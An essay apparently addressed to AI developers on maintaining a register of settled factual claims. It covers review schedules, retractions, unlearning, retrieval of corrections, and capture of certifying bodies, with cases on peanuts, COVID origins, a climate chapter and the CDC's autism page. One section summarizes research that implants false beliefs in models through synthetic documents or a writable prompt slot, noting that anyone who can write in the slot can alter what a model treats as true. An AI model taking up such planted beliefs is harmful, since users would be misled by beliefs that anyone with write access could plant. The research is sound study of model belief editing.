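Assuming a constant hazard, 22 percent of reviews should need updating within two years, close to the 23 percent observed. The assumption fails at the start, because 7 percent were already out of date on the day of publication. Reviewers stop searching for studies well before their review comes out, so a developer should count a review's age from the date of the last search. The hazard also varies by subject, and cardiovascular reviews went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others.

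For the cardiology recommendations, calculating the hazard requires a guess about the time between editions. AHA/ACC (2016), a guideline from the societies that wrote the recommendations, says that full revisions generally come every five years. If 3.8 percent of the best-supported recommendations fall in five years, the hazard is −ln(0.962)/5, or 0.77 percent a year. The true hazard is probably lower, because some of the actual gaps were longer than five years. The oldest guideline in the sample dates from 1998, and none of the revisions came out before 2006.

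The developer then chooses the largest acceptable chance, ε, that contrary evidence has appeared since the last check without anyone at the company noticing. The claim is due for review after

*t* = −ln(1 − ε) / λ years.

With ε at 1 percent and a hazard of 0.77 percent, this gives 0.01005/0.0077, or about 1.3 years.

| Kind of claim | Yearly hazard | Review if ε = 1% | Review if ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
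| Cardiology recommendation backed by several trials | 0.77% | 16 months | 6.6 years |
| Any top-grade cardiology recommendation | 1.9% | 6 months | 2.7 years |
| Conclusion of a systematic review | 12.6% | 1 month | 5 months |

The one-year interval in the MMR record would satisfy a 1 percent limit as long as the hazard is no more than about 1 percent a year, and for that claim it is probably far lower. Vickers maintains that a claim with true consensus behind it is never overturned, which would make the hazard zero. But a developer who believed this would have no reason to schedule reviews and no chance of finding out that the belief was false.

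The formula also gives the number of mistakes to expect between reviews. In a register of 10,000 claims with a hazard of 0.77 percent a year, about 77 would be overturned each year. If each claim were reviewed annually, with the reviews spread evenly through the year, about 38 claims would be out of date at any given moment. To reduce that number, the developer can watch for events such as a retraction, a large new trial or a new edition of a guideline, and use the scheduled review to catch any changes this monitoring misses.

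### The advice to keep peanuts from infants

In 1998 a British government committee advised families with a history of allergies not to give peanuts to children under three. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice for high-risk infants in 2000. Both recommendations rested on the claim that keeping peanuts from these infants lowers their risk of peanut allergy, because a baby's immature immune system might become sensitive to a food eaten too early.

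There were reasons from the start to doubt the claim. No trial had tested it, and the academy itself wrote that conclusive studies weren't yet available. Peanut allergy then became more common among American children, rising from 0.4 percent in 1997 to 1.4 percent in 2008 in household surveys. This was the opposite of what the advice was supposed to achieve, though it didn't prove that the advice was harmful, since other things had changed too.

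In 2008 George Du Toit, Gideon Lack and colleagues compared Jewish schoolchildren in Britain and Israel. About 1.85 percent of the British children had a peanut allergy, compared with 0.17 percent of the Israeli children, who had commonly eaten peanut snacks as babies. The academy withdrew its advice the same year because it saw no convincing evidence that waiting helped, and the British government followed in 2009.

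The same London group then settled the question with a trial called LEAP (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy), published in 2015. The researchers recruited 640 infants aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. They randomly assigned half to eat peanut products regularly and half to avoid them until age five. At that age, 17.2 percent of the children who had avoided peanuts were allergic, compared with 3.2 percent of those who had eaten them. The old advice would have caused about one extra allergy for every seven such children who followed it.

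A 95 percent confidence threshold, applied to the evidence, would have kept the claim that avoiding peanuts protects children off the register in 2000, because the experts who gave that advice said they lacked conclusive studies. A developer who accepted whatever the leading professional body recommended would have added the claim, and the model would have repeated it to parents for eight years. The model could safely have told them that the academy recommended waiting to introduce peanuts, which was true until 2008. A yearly review would have caught the withdrawal of that advice seven years before the trial.

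### Facebook and the claim that COVID-19 was man-made

On 8 February 2021 Facebook added several statements to the list of false claims it removed, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and others. One was that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured." On 26 May, 107 days later, the company said that it would stop removing this claim, citing ongoing investigations into the origin of the virus. President Biden had that day announced a 90-day intelligence review of the question. (Meta's Oversight Board later examined the company's wider COVID-19 policy.)

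This reversal differs from the peanut case because nobody has shown that the virus was man-made. Facebook withdrew a verdict it could no longer defend, but it had no better grounds for the opposite verdict.

The word "man-made" should have been the first warning, because it could mean that scientists built the virus as a weapon, that they altered a natural virus for research, or, to a careless reader, that a natural virus escaped from a laboratory. The evidence against some of these claims was much stronger than against others. In March 2020 Kristian Andersen and colleagues had argued from the virus's genome that nobody had engineered it, and their argument had some force. A genome reveals much less about whether a researcher caught a natural virus while collecting or storing samples. Three separate entries would have let a developer firmly reject the bioweapon story and leave the possibility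 of a laboratory accident open.

The certifiers were also less independent, and had less evidence, than their confidence suggested. Peter Daszak organized a much-cited letter in *The Lancet* in February 2020 that condemned theories of an unnatural origin. His organization had funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but the signatories declared no competing interests. Messages that a congressional committee released in 2023 show that Andersen and some of his coauthors took a laboratory origin seriously in early 2020, though they say the evidence changed their minds. In March 2021, the head of the WHO said that its investigators had struggled to get raw data in China and that the laboratory hypothesis needed more investigation. In May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that a laboratory accident and a natural spillover both remained viable explanations.

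A percentage threshold alone might not have kept the claim out. Few virologists publicly favored a laboratory origin in 2020, so a count of papers or statements could have passed 95 percent. Consulting fact-checkers wouldn't have helped either, because PolitiFact rated the claim that the virus was man-made "pants on fire" in September 2020 and didn't withdraw that rating until May 2021. An anonymous poll probably would have helped. When 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists gave their own probabilities in a survey reported in 2024, the average was 77 percent for a natural origin and 21 percent for a research accident. Applying Miller's conditions for trusting agreement, which include several kinds of evidence and experts without a common interest, would have raised doubts in February 2021 without any poll.

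### Claims that expire

"The Riemann hypothesis is unproved" was true from 1859 until November 2026, when Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude. Nobody who had approved the claim before then had made a mistake. A developer should record expired claims like this one separately from claims that were wrong when approved, because counting them as errors would make a reliable certifier look unreliable.

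Expiry is common in medicine too. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* counts a reversal only if a society now recommends against a practice it used to recommend and hasn't replaced that practice with a newer one. Without the second condition, every practice replaced by a better one would be counted as a mistake. In the ten years that Prasad's group reviewed, 756 articles found a new practice better than the standard one, five times the number of reversals. A claim that some drug is the best available treatment is therefore much more likely to expire than to have been wrong.

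Review dates also depend on whether a claim is permanent or describes the current state of the world. A permanent claim such as "smoking causes lung cancer" doesn't become less true with time, though people have more chances to discover a mistake. A claim about the current state of the world can become false overnight, and how long it has been true may be a poor guide to how long it will stay true. After 167 years without a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a simple extrapolation would have put the chance of one in the next year at well under 1 percent. But AI had already produced proofs about Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills that autumn, so a developer had good reason to expect claims that a mathematical problem is unsolved to go out of date faster than before.

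The label needed to change twice within about a day. On the Friday of the release, the right answer was that someone had published a proof and others were checking it. By Saturday, independent mathematicians had announced that several proof checkers had accepted every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). General news coverage, such as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), was still appearing on Monday. A developer who followed the certifier's announcements would have known sooner than one who waited for the news.

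The replacement label should be scoped as carefully as the original. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib organizations' endorsement covered the classical conjecture, but Alpöge's code also proves a more general result. A developer should enter that result as a separate claim with its own certifier.

Adding a date prevents some of this trouble. For example, "Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 November 2026" will always be true. But a user who asks about the hypothesis wants to know its current status, so the claim record should mark such entries as liable to go out of date and have the model look them up before answering.

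### Retraining and retracted papers

Changing a claim record takes a minute, but the model has already learned the old answer. Retraining it on the corrected label may take months, and copies of the old model that people have downloaded will keep giving the old answer.

Training a model on text published after a correction doesn't guarantee that its answers will reflect the correction. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three downloadable models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The papers had attracted unusual attention online, and journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-OSS classified 82 percent of them as not retracted, Google's Gemma 3 84 percent, and DeepSeek R1 88 percent.

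The models had learned something about retractions, because on tens of thousands of unretracted papers they wrongly reported a retraction only about once in 900 answers, far less often than they reported one for retracted papers. They often explained a wrong "no" by saying that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that they searched the abstract instead of using what they had learned. Even when they correctly identified a retraction, they usually got the details wrong. Thelwall tested the models offline, but a model with web access could check whether a paper had been retracted.

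His test shows that a developer can't count on a model to discount the findings of a retracted paper, though it doesn't show how often the model repeats them as fact. When a journal retracts a study, someone has to find every claim record that lists it, remove it as evidence and decide whether the remaining certifiers are enough. Often they will be, because a retracted paper can reach a true conclusion that better studies also support.

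### Making a model forget a claim

*Unlearning* means training a model further so that it stops giving certain answers. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested whether unlearning removes a claim or only changes the model's responses to the questions used in training. They wrote two differently worded sets of questions about the same claims, trained a model to forget the answers to one set, and tested it on both.

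One method was used to remove 141 claims from retracted papers from OLMo, a small model. The model's rate of exact answers fell from 88 to 45 percent on the wording used in training, but only from 85 to 78 percent on a second wording. Training on the second wording carried over better, lowering the rate on the first to 55 percent, but it also lowered the model's score from 87 to 68 percent on related claims it was supposed to keep. Another method removed the claims from a Llama model under both wordings, but the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 65 to 51 percent.

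Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress the wording used in training. A developer should therefore test a withdrawal only with questions it did not use in training. Developers also shouldn't try to make a model forget a famous error. If a parent asks about Wakefield's paper, the model should be able to explain what he claimed and that *The Lancet* retracted the paper.

### Looking up the correction

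A model can instead consult the register while it answers, so a withdrawal takes effect the same day. The difficulty is getting the model to use what it finds.

Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, invented detailed events for 2030 to 2035, such as typhoons and a World Cup, which no model could have learned about in training. When they gave a small Llama model the relevant facts through several lookup methods, it answered only 17 percent of questions correctly on average. It declined to answer 73 percent of the time, even when it had the facts it needed. A model has some reason to decline questions about a future event such as the 2034 World Cup, so it may accept a correction about peanuts more readily.

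The researchers then trained models on invented news articles about the events and on pairs of good and bad answers, including examples of when to decline. This improved accuracy by about 14 points over earlier methods. Models given both this training and ten retrieved facts did best on every type of question. A developer could start retrieving facts immediately and add the training at the next opportunity.

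### Training on synthetic documents

Developers can also teach a correction with *synthetic documents*. They have a model write thousands of news stories, textbook passages and other texts that take the new claim for granted, then train the AI on them. In most studies of this method, researchers implant false facts so that they can tell what the AI learned from the documents.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on 40,000 such documents and as many ordinary web texts for each fact. One of their 24 false facts was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained model used 450°F when it wrote code for a smart oven and reasoned from it when it estimated a bakery's maintenance costs. It usually defended such beliefs through four turns of argument with another model. Telling it that it had just been trained on something false made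 little difference. Stating the false fact in the prompt instead of training on it worked until someone challenged the model, and directly editing the part of the network that stores a fact didn't produce a coherent belief.

The method was much less reliable when a claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to treat an inverse cube law of gravity as true used that law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text. True corrections should be easier to teach because they fit the rest of what the model has learned, but an error that millions of web pages repeat will still be hard to correct. If the correction later proves wrong, the same resistance to change will make it harder for users to argue the model out of it.

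Later work gives more reasons for caution. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that synthetic documents could reliably create new associations but had unpredictable effects when they had to override old ones. Their model expressed the new view and defended it under pressure, yet further training brought out behavior that the new view was supposed to prevent. Withdrawing a label means overriding an old association, so a good score on questions about the claim may be misleading. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists damage to a model's abilities and to the coherence of its preferences among the method's known drawbacks.

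Preparing a new set of documents for each fact is also slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any fact placed in a marked slot in its instructions. The original model acted on a new false fact without mentioning its source 9 percent of the time. That rate rose to 65 percent after training on documents about 100 facts, and to 86 percent after 10,000. Under pressure from users, the trained model abandoned the facts more readily than models each trained on a single fact. But it kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, which training on a single false fact had weakened. Neither approach measurably lowered scores on three standard ability tests.

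This approach is appealing for corrections because a developer could change an entry without retraining the model. The researchers counted answers that cited the slot as failures, but a developer might prefer answers that show where a correction came from. The danger is that anyone who can write in the slot can change what the model treats as true, including people with no authority over the register.

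These experiments mostly try to replace or erase a belief. To match Facebook's reversal, a developer would instead have had to teach a model that was sure COVID-19 was not man-made to treat the question as open. Training it on synthetic documents that say the virus was man-made would go too far. Examples of hedged answers would probably work better, but the developer would then need to check that the model hadn't also started hedging on whether a virus causes the disease.

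## Detecting capture and political pressure on certifiers

Certifiers sometimes change their verdicts when the evidence hasn't changed. One possible cause is *capture*, in which a company, campaign group or government with a stake in the answer gains undue influence over the certifier. Another is *politicization*, in which the verdicts, and people's trust in them, begin to follow political allegiance. Developers who copy every official change into their claim records will sometimes give a model verdicts shaped by these pressures, but they will miss real corrections if they dismiss unwelcome changes as political.

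### The climate chapter in the judges' manual

The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* helps American federal judges decide which expert testimony a jury may hear. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education arm of the federal courts, first published it in 1994 and now produces it with the National Academies. The fourth edition came out in December 2025 and was the first to include a chapter on climate science. Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, has followed the dispute over this edition. Jessica Wentz, a legal scholar, and Radley Horton, a climate scientist, wrote the climate chapter. Both are affiliated with Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, which develops legal strategies for fighting climate change.

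Republican officials objected within weeks. On 14 January the House Judiciary Committee (2026) wrote to the judicial center about possible coordination with the Environmental Law Institute, which runs a climate program for judges. On 29 January, 27 state attorneys general demanded that the center withdraw the chapter. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026) quotes their argument that it put the judiciary "firmly on one side" of disputes now before the courts. Four days later, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law (2026), 22 of the attorneys general urged Congress to investigate the center and consider ending its funding. On 6 February the center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, replied in a single sentence that the center had omitted the chapter, without giving a reason.

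For six months, the National Academies refused to remove the climate chapter. Briefly's *National Academies of Sciences says no to demands it remove climate info* recounts their two-sentence reply to the attorneys general, which said that the chapter had gone through the same procedures as every other and would stay on their website. Republican officials then targeted their funding. Clark (2026), in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*, reports that Republican attorneys general asked the administration in March to revoke both institutions' federal grants. In May, House Republicans asked it to investigate whether to bar the academies from all federal funding. In July, President Trump ordered officials to look at the academies' contracts and grants.

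About three weeks later, on 7 August, the academies took down the chapter. The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) announced an independent review of how they had produced the chapter and stressed that the validity of climate science wasn't in question. A spokesperson expected the review to finish by the fall, but the academy had apparently not published a result by early December.

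### Who wrote the chapter

The most detailed criticism comes from Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has long been skeptical of studies that link particular weather disasters to climate change. In March, his *Who Actually Wrote the Climate Manual for Federal Judges* (Pielke, 2026) compared the chapter with a 2020 law review article by Wentz, Horton and Michael Burger. Burger directs the Sabin Center and also works with the law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing fossil fuel companies. Pielke had Claude compare the texts and published a spreadsheet of examples. In the two sections on attributing climate change and extreme weather to their causes, he found that 41 to 48 percent of the text matched the article or lightly reworded it.

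Pielke calls this ghost authorship, a form of research misconduct. The overlap alone doesn't establish that, because Wentz and Horton were reusing an article they had helped to write, and they disclosed in a footnote that they had adapted and excerpted earlier publications. Pielke also argues that Burger met two of the authorship criteria set by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, but the committee requires authors to meet all four.

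Emails that the House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority released on 30 September make the charge more serious. *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies* (Pielke, 2026) quotes the main ones. In December 2022 an adviser to the academies invited Burger to write the chapter and suggested his article as a source. Burger disclosed his court work, and in March 2023 the committee of judges and scientists overseeing the manual decided he shouldn't be an author. It kept Wentz and Horton, and warned them to make clear how hard it is to trace climate damage to specific sources. Burger continued to help draft and edit the chapter, in his own words, "behind the scenes." The published chapter acknowledges him as a reviewer.

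The majority had already taken a side when it chose which emails to release, and the emails don't show how the academies came to pick Burger. But the problem is clear without the full correspondence. The oversight committee had excluded a lawyer because of his cases, yet he worked on the chapter anyway, and judges reading it had no way to know that.

Pielke also found a misquotation. The IPCC had written that confidence "about past and future changes in weather and climate extremes" had increased. In the chapter, this became increased confidence "in extreme-event attribution," the method that many plaintiffs rely on. The change gives judges the impression that the IPCC had endorsed the method in that sentence. The underlying science still has substance, since the same IPCC report calls it an established fact that human emissions have made some extremes more frequent or more intense.

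Defenders of the chapter point to the review it went through. Marcia McNutt, then the academy's president, wrote that the oversight committee had reviewed the draft and that a separate group of judges and scientists had reviewed it anonymously. Mogensen's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges' manual* reprints a statement in which Wentz and Horton likewise say that the chapter met the same standards as the rest of the manual. The law professor David Faigman told Eos that experts writing about the measles vaccine would have no duty to include its opponents.

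Faigman's argument is a good answer to the attorneys general, who complained that the authors hadn't cited the scientists behind a recent Department of Energy report. Five climate contrarians wrote that report, and E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump* says a judge rebuked the department for preparing it in secret. But neither Faigman nor McNutt answers the objection about Burger. Anonymous reviewers who can catch scientific mistakes still can't allow for a conflict of interest unless somebody tells them about it.

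A simpler safeguard would have been to choose authors from different institutions. Schachtman (2026), in *The FJC Retracts Climate Science Chapter in New Reference Manual*, complains that Wentz and Horton had published together and shared a position on climate litigation. He argues that commitment to a cause can bias people as much as money does. Schachtman, a lawyer, admits he hadn't read the chapter, but this objection doesn't depend on its contents.

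Both sides seem to be partly right. The academies handled the authorship badly, and the judicial center removed the chapter without identifying a single error. Pielke's comparison had been public since March, but the academies acted only after the president threatened their funding in July. The timing suggests that the threats affected them too, though they may have been examining the complaints in the meantime.

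Wentz and Horton quoted the IPCC's finding that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet. The attorneys general objected that such conclusions would support findings of liability, which is no reason to think them false. The finding rests on the IPCC's evidence, so removing a chapter that quoted it should not change its record in the register of settled claims. "This company's emissions caused the damage from that flood" is a different claim, and the oversight committee's warning is a reason to treat it as unsettled.

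The case also shows that some endorsements are weak evidence. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the manual's foreword and mentioned climate science in it, but she told lawmakers in July that she hadn't read the chapter. A developer who counted her as a second certifier would have been relying on someone who hadn't reviewed the material.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said on its website that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November, it replaced the page with one stating that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim" because studies haven't ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The CDC also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link.

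The CDC kept the old statement as a heading, with an asterisk. Axios' *CDC changes website to promote debunked vaccines-autism link* explains that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had made an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician whose support he needed to win confirmation. The CDC acknowledged in a footnote that it kept the heading because of this agreement. Software that collected only the headings of official pages would have recorded no change.

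The *Washington Post* reported that the agency's career scientists learned of the new text when the public did. A health department spokesman said the page now reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science," but didn't answer questions about who had been involved. Three months earlier, the White House had fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, who later testified that Kennedy had pressed her to approve vaccine recommendations in advance.

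FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* examines the new arguments. The CDC conceded that reviews had found strong evidence against a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, but objected that all of it was observational. A randomized trial would mean withholding a proven vaccine from children, so nobody will run one. The agency also cited a 2014 study that compared the trend in autism cases with the trend in aluminum, an ingredient of several vaccines. Such comparisons are very weak evidence, because many things rose over the same years.

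A study of 1.2 million Danish children found no association between aluminum in vaccines and autism. The CDC picked out two of the study's 15 supplementary figures and tables to cast doubt on that result. But the study's secondary analyses included more than 540 comparisons. Even if vaccines had no effect on anything, a 5 percent significance level would produce about 27 significant results by chance (540 × 0.05), roughly half of them pointing toward harm.

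The CDC was right that researchers haven't tested every infant vaccine on its own. They have mostly tested particular suspicions, such as the MMR vaccine, the preservative thimerosal, aluminum, and the number of vaccines a child receives. A developer could respond by keeping a separate record for each suspicion and having the model say that there is no good evidence linking other vaccines to autism. But the same gap in testing existed before the CDC changed its page, and it is not evidence that a link is likely.

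Medical bodies rejected the change. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, cited more than 40 high-quality studies covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries. In December a World Health Organization committee on vaccine safety reviewed the research again and found no causal link. That month the US health department ended grants worth nearly $12 million to the pediatrics academy, and a judge soon ordered it to restore them. The academy kept its position throughout. When a certifier keeps its position despite an attempt to punish it, its verdict deserves somewhat more trust than one that nobody has challenged.

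In The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025), autism researcher Maureen Durkin describes most of the CDC's information on autism, apart from its vaccine claims, as accurate and helpful. Another researcher, Eric Fombonne, would trust new findings from the agency only if it announced its analyses in advance and released all the data and code. He also alleges that Kennedy has a hidden interest in lawsuits over aluminum in vaccines. A developer could adopt Fombonne's conditions for claims about vaccines and continue to rely on the CDC for other topics, such as the symptoms of food poisoning.

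The earlier rule for combining certifiers handles this case well. A dissent from an expert body keeps a claim open until someone answers it in writing. The CDC's dissent came with no new study, so it takes only a paragraph to answer. If a developer had automatically deferred to the national health agency, its model would have told American parents that the question was open.

Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after test of whether chatbots' answers changed when the page did. Such a test would be easy to run. A tester could put the same questions to a model whose training data ended before 19 November 2025, once with web search and once without. The new page wouldn't be in the training data, so any extra hedging with search would come from the search results. Repeating the test with the CDC's site blocked would show how much of the hedging came from that site. Developers could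 do this whenever an official body reverses itself on a settled claim.

### Sugar, drug companies and guideline authors

Commercial capture is usually less visible, and outsiders may not discover it for decades. In 1967 three Harvard nutritionists published a review of diet and heart disease in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They concluded that the only change in diet needed to prevent heart disease was to eat less cholesterol and replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat. In 2016 Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz reported, based on the sugar industry's own letters, that a trade group, the Sugar Research Foundation, had paid the nutritionists $6,500 (about $50,000 in 2016 dollars) for the review. The foundation also set the review's objective, supplied articles and saw drafts before publication. The nutritionists disclosed none of this, and the journal did not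 then require them to.

The payment may not have changed the Harvard researchers' minds. The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer argued in 2018 that industry funding was normal then, that the dairy industry supported some of the same scientists, and that the Harvard group already considered fat the main danger. One of the three, Mark Hegsted, later backed federal dietary goals that told Americans to eat less sugar as well as less fat. If Johns and Oppenheimer are right, the foundation could choose researchers whose honest views suited it and pay to make those views more prominent, without needing to corrupt anybody.

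The word "only" in the review's confident conclusion should have stood out to a developer reading it in 1967, even though the authors were respected and the journal was a leading one. Health bodies still recommend replacing saturated fat with unsaturated fat, but "only" also implied that sugar didn't matter. That implied claim was the weak part of the conclusion, and it was the part the sponsor wanted. When a certifier's wording goes beyond its evidence, it is worth asking who benefits from the overstatement.

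Larger studies show that such influence is common but moderate. A 2017 Cochrane review led by Andreas Lundh found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favorable conclusions 34 percent more often than other studies. Part of that gap may exist because companies test the products most likely to succeed.

In 2011, Jennifer Neuman and colleagues examined 14 North American guidelines on diabetes and high cholesterol and found that 150 of the 288 panel members (52 percent) had financial conflicts of interest, including 8 of the 73 who had formally declared none. In 2020, Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues studied whether such conflicts affect the advice. Guidelines whose authors had conflicts were 26 percent more likely to favor the product, but this result is inconclusive because the confidence interval ran from 7 percent less likely to 69 percent more likely. When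 the researchers added advisory committees, opinion pieces and review articles, the estimate was still 26 percent, but the interval narrowed to 9 to 44 percent.

Neuman's group also found that only 16 percent of panel members had conflicts of interest when a government sponsored the guideline, compared with 69 percent otherwise. For claims about drugs, relying on government agencies instead of medical societies therefore lowers the commercial risk, but it raises the political risk, as the CDC shows. A developer does better using some of each.

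### Warning signs

The cases suggest five things to look for when a certifier issues or changes a verdict. The table applies them to both sides of the climate dispute, since a developer who checks only its political opponents for capture will miss any capture on its own side.

| Warning sign | Sugar review, 1967 | Climate chapter as published | Removal of the chapter | New CDC page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
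| Changed verdict without new evidence | No earlier verdict | No earlier verdict | Yes at the judicial center; the academies cited doubts about process | Yes |
| Usual staff or procedures bypassed | None known | Yes, Burger kept working on it | Unknown | Yes |
| Undisclosed interests | Yes | Yes, Burger's role | None known | Alleged |
| Conflict with peer bodies abroad | Unclear | Not on human-caused warming | No, neither body disputed the science | Yes |
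| Threats to money or jobs | None known | None known | Yes | Yes, the director's dismissal |

No single sign is conclusive. The American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew its advice on peanuts without a new trial, but its own experts made the decision and published their reasons, and the British government soon followed. A developer who treated every change without a new trial as political would have kept the bad advice for another seven years.

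A rough calculation shows why two signs are much stronger than one. Suppose outside pressure causes 5 percent of all changes in certifiers' verdicts. Suppose also that a given sign appears in 90 percent of those cases and in 10 percent of ordinary corrections. After seeing one sign, a developer should put the probability of pressure at

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32 percent.

A second, independent sign with the same rates raises this to 81 percent. In practice the second sign adds less, because signs often occur together. An official who bypasses the staff, for example, probably has no new study either. The input figures are invented, but the lesson doesn't depend on their exact values. One sign is a reason to look into a change, and two or three are a reason not to copy it until somebody has checked the evidence behind it.

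During that check, the model can keep the last verdict the certifier reached through its normal procedure, but it should still report the change accurately. If a user asks what the CDC now writes about vaccines and autism, the model should give the new wording, the date, and the fact that the agency cited no new evidence strong enough to justify the change. The developer should also set a deadline, perhaps 60 days, because an indefinite freeze would let the developer ignore any correction it disliked.

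The signs work badly for influence like the sugar industry's, which began before there was a verdict to change. In such cases, a developer has to look for interests directly. It can ask every certifier to say who paid for a report, who drafted it, who commented on drafts, and whether the organizers excluded anybody because of a conflict of interest. An honest answer from the academies to the last question would have exposed the problem with the climate chapter in 2025.

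### When one pressure moves every certifier

Using several certifiers protects against independent mistakes. If three certifiers each get 5 percent of true-or-false claims wrong, and their errors are independent, the probability that all three are wrong about a given claim is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

Now suppose there is a 3 percent chance that a single pressure pushes all three to the wrong verdict, and that otherwise they err independently as before. The probability that all three are wrong becomes

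0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05³ ≈ 3.01 percent,

about 240 times as high. More certifiers of the same kind hardly help. With ten of them, the second term practically disappears, but the total can't fall below 3 percent. Better certifiers don't help either, because the 3 percent has nothing to do with how careful their scientists are.

This also limits what a developer can infer from unanimity. The three will agree on the right answer with probability 0.97 × 0.95³, or about 83.2 percent, and on the wrong one about 3.0 percent of the time. Their unanimous verdicts are therefore wrong about 3.5 percent of the time. Such a verdict would pass a 95 percent threshold but fail a 99 percent one, even though it would be nearly certain if their errors were independent.

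Adding a fourth certifier that the pressure can't reach greatly reduces the chance that all of them are wrong. If it is also wrong 5 percent of the time, all four are wrong with probability 0.03 × 0.05 + 0.97 × 0.05⁴, or about 0.15 percent, and when all four agree they are right about 99.8 percent of the time.

In the American cases, one government can threaten the budget or leadership of three institutions that look independent and have different staffs, methods and subjects. Congress funds the Federal Judicial Center, the academies rely heavily on federal contracts, and the president's appointees run the CDC. The government can also put pressure on the developer. A developer choosing certifiers should therefore ask who funds each one and who can dismiss its leaders, as well as whether they use the same data.

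Foreign certifiers help most against national political pressure. Danish researchers studying Danish children, for example, don't depend on the US health secretary. Foreign certifiers help less against a drug company that sells in both countries and funds specialists in each. In that case, a publicly funded body would be a better fourth certifier than a foreign medical society. When a company and a government both want people to believe a claim, a developer may need to look for evidence from before either had an interest in it.

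Publication dates offer some protection, because later pressure can't influence the findings of a report already in print. All the reports and studies in the MMR record came out before Kennedy took office. The National Academies could withdraw their report, as they did with the climate chapter, but the studies behind it would still exist. The developer should keep its own copies of the reports and studies, and add a line to the "Independence" field naming anyone who could put pressure on all the listed certifiers at once.

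## When governments set the standard of truth for AI

A government that wants to change a model's answers can set terms for the developer without first pressuring a scientific body. The United States has done this since 2025 through its rules for buying AI.

### The US purchasing rules

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking," requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory." The second, "ideological neutrality," requires the model to be a nonpartisan tool and bars its developer from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments unless users ask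 for them or can readily see them.

The first principle directs developers to hedge when reliable information conflicts, but doesn't identify which information is reliable. The two principles can also conflict, and the order doesn't specify which takes priority. For example, "No, the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism" is accurate, but an official who considers the question open could call it dogma.

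That December, White House budget director Russell Vought issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which told agencies how to write the principles into contracts. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to complain about answers that violate the principles. Large developers already publish most of this.

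For some uses, an agency can ask for more, such as what the developer did in training that affects factual accuracy, how it tested for bias, and what the model's hidden instructions are for cases where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. That last item is the closest the memo comes to addressing settled claims. The memo doesn't require agencies to ask which claims a vendor treats as settled, or on what evidence.

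Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to give their own staff a way to report answers that break the rules. The vendor's complaint channel can be as simple as a general inbox. Contracts should make the requirements a condition of payment, so an agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation. The memo exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

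### Who decides whether an answer is true

Vought names no certifier. Each agency judges whether a model complies, using what the vendor has told it and what its staff report.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of 8 May to its contracting officers, shows how one agency enforces such a standard. Under the attached contract clause, the government decides whether a contractor has materially failed to comply, and its decision must be reasonable. It then gives the contractor written notice and a deadline to fix the problem at the contractor's own expense. If the contractor misses the deadline, the department can withhold payment, stop using parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation or terminate the contract. The contractor can challenge these decisions under ordinary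 federal contract law, so a judge might eventually have to rule on whether a model's answer was accurate.

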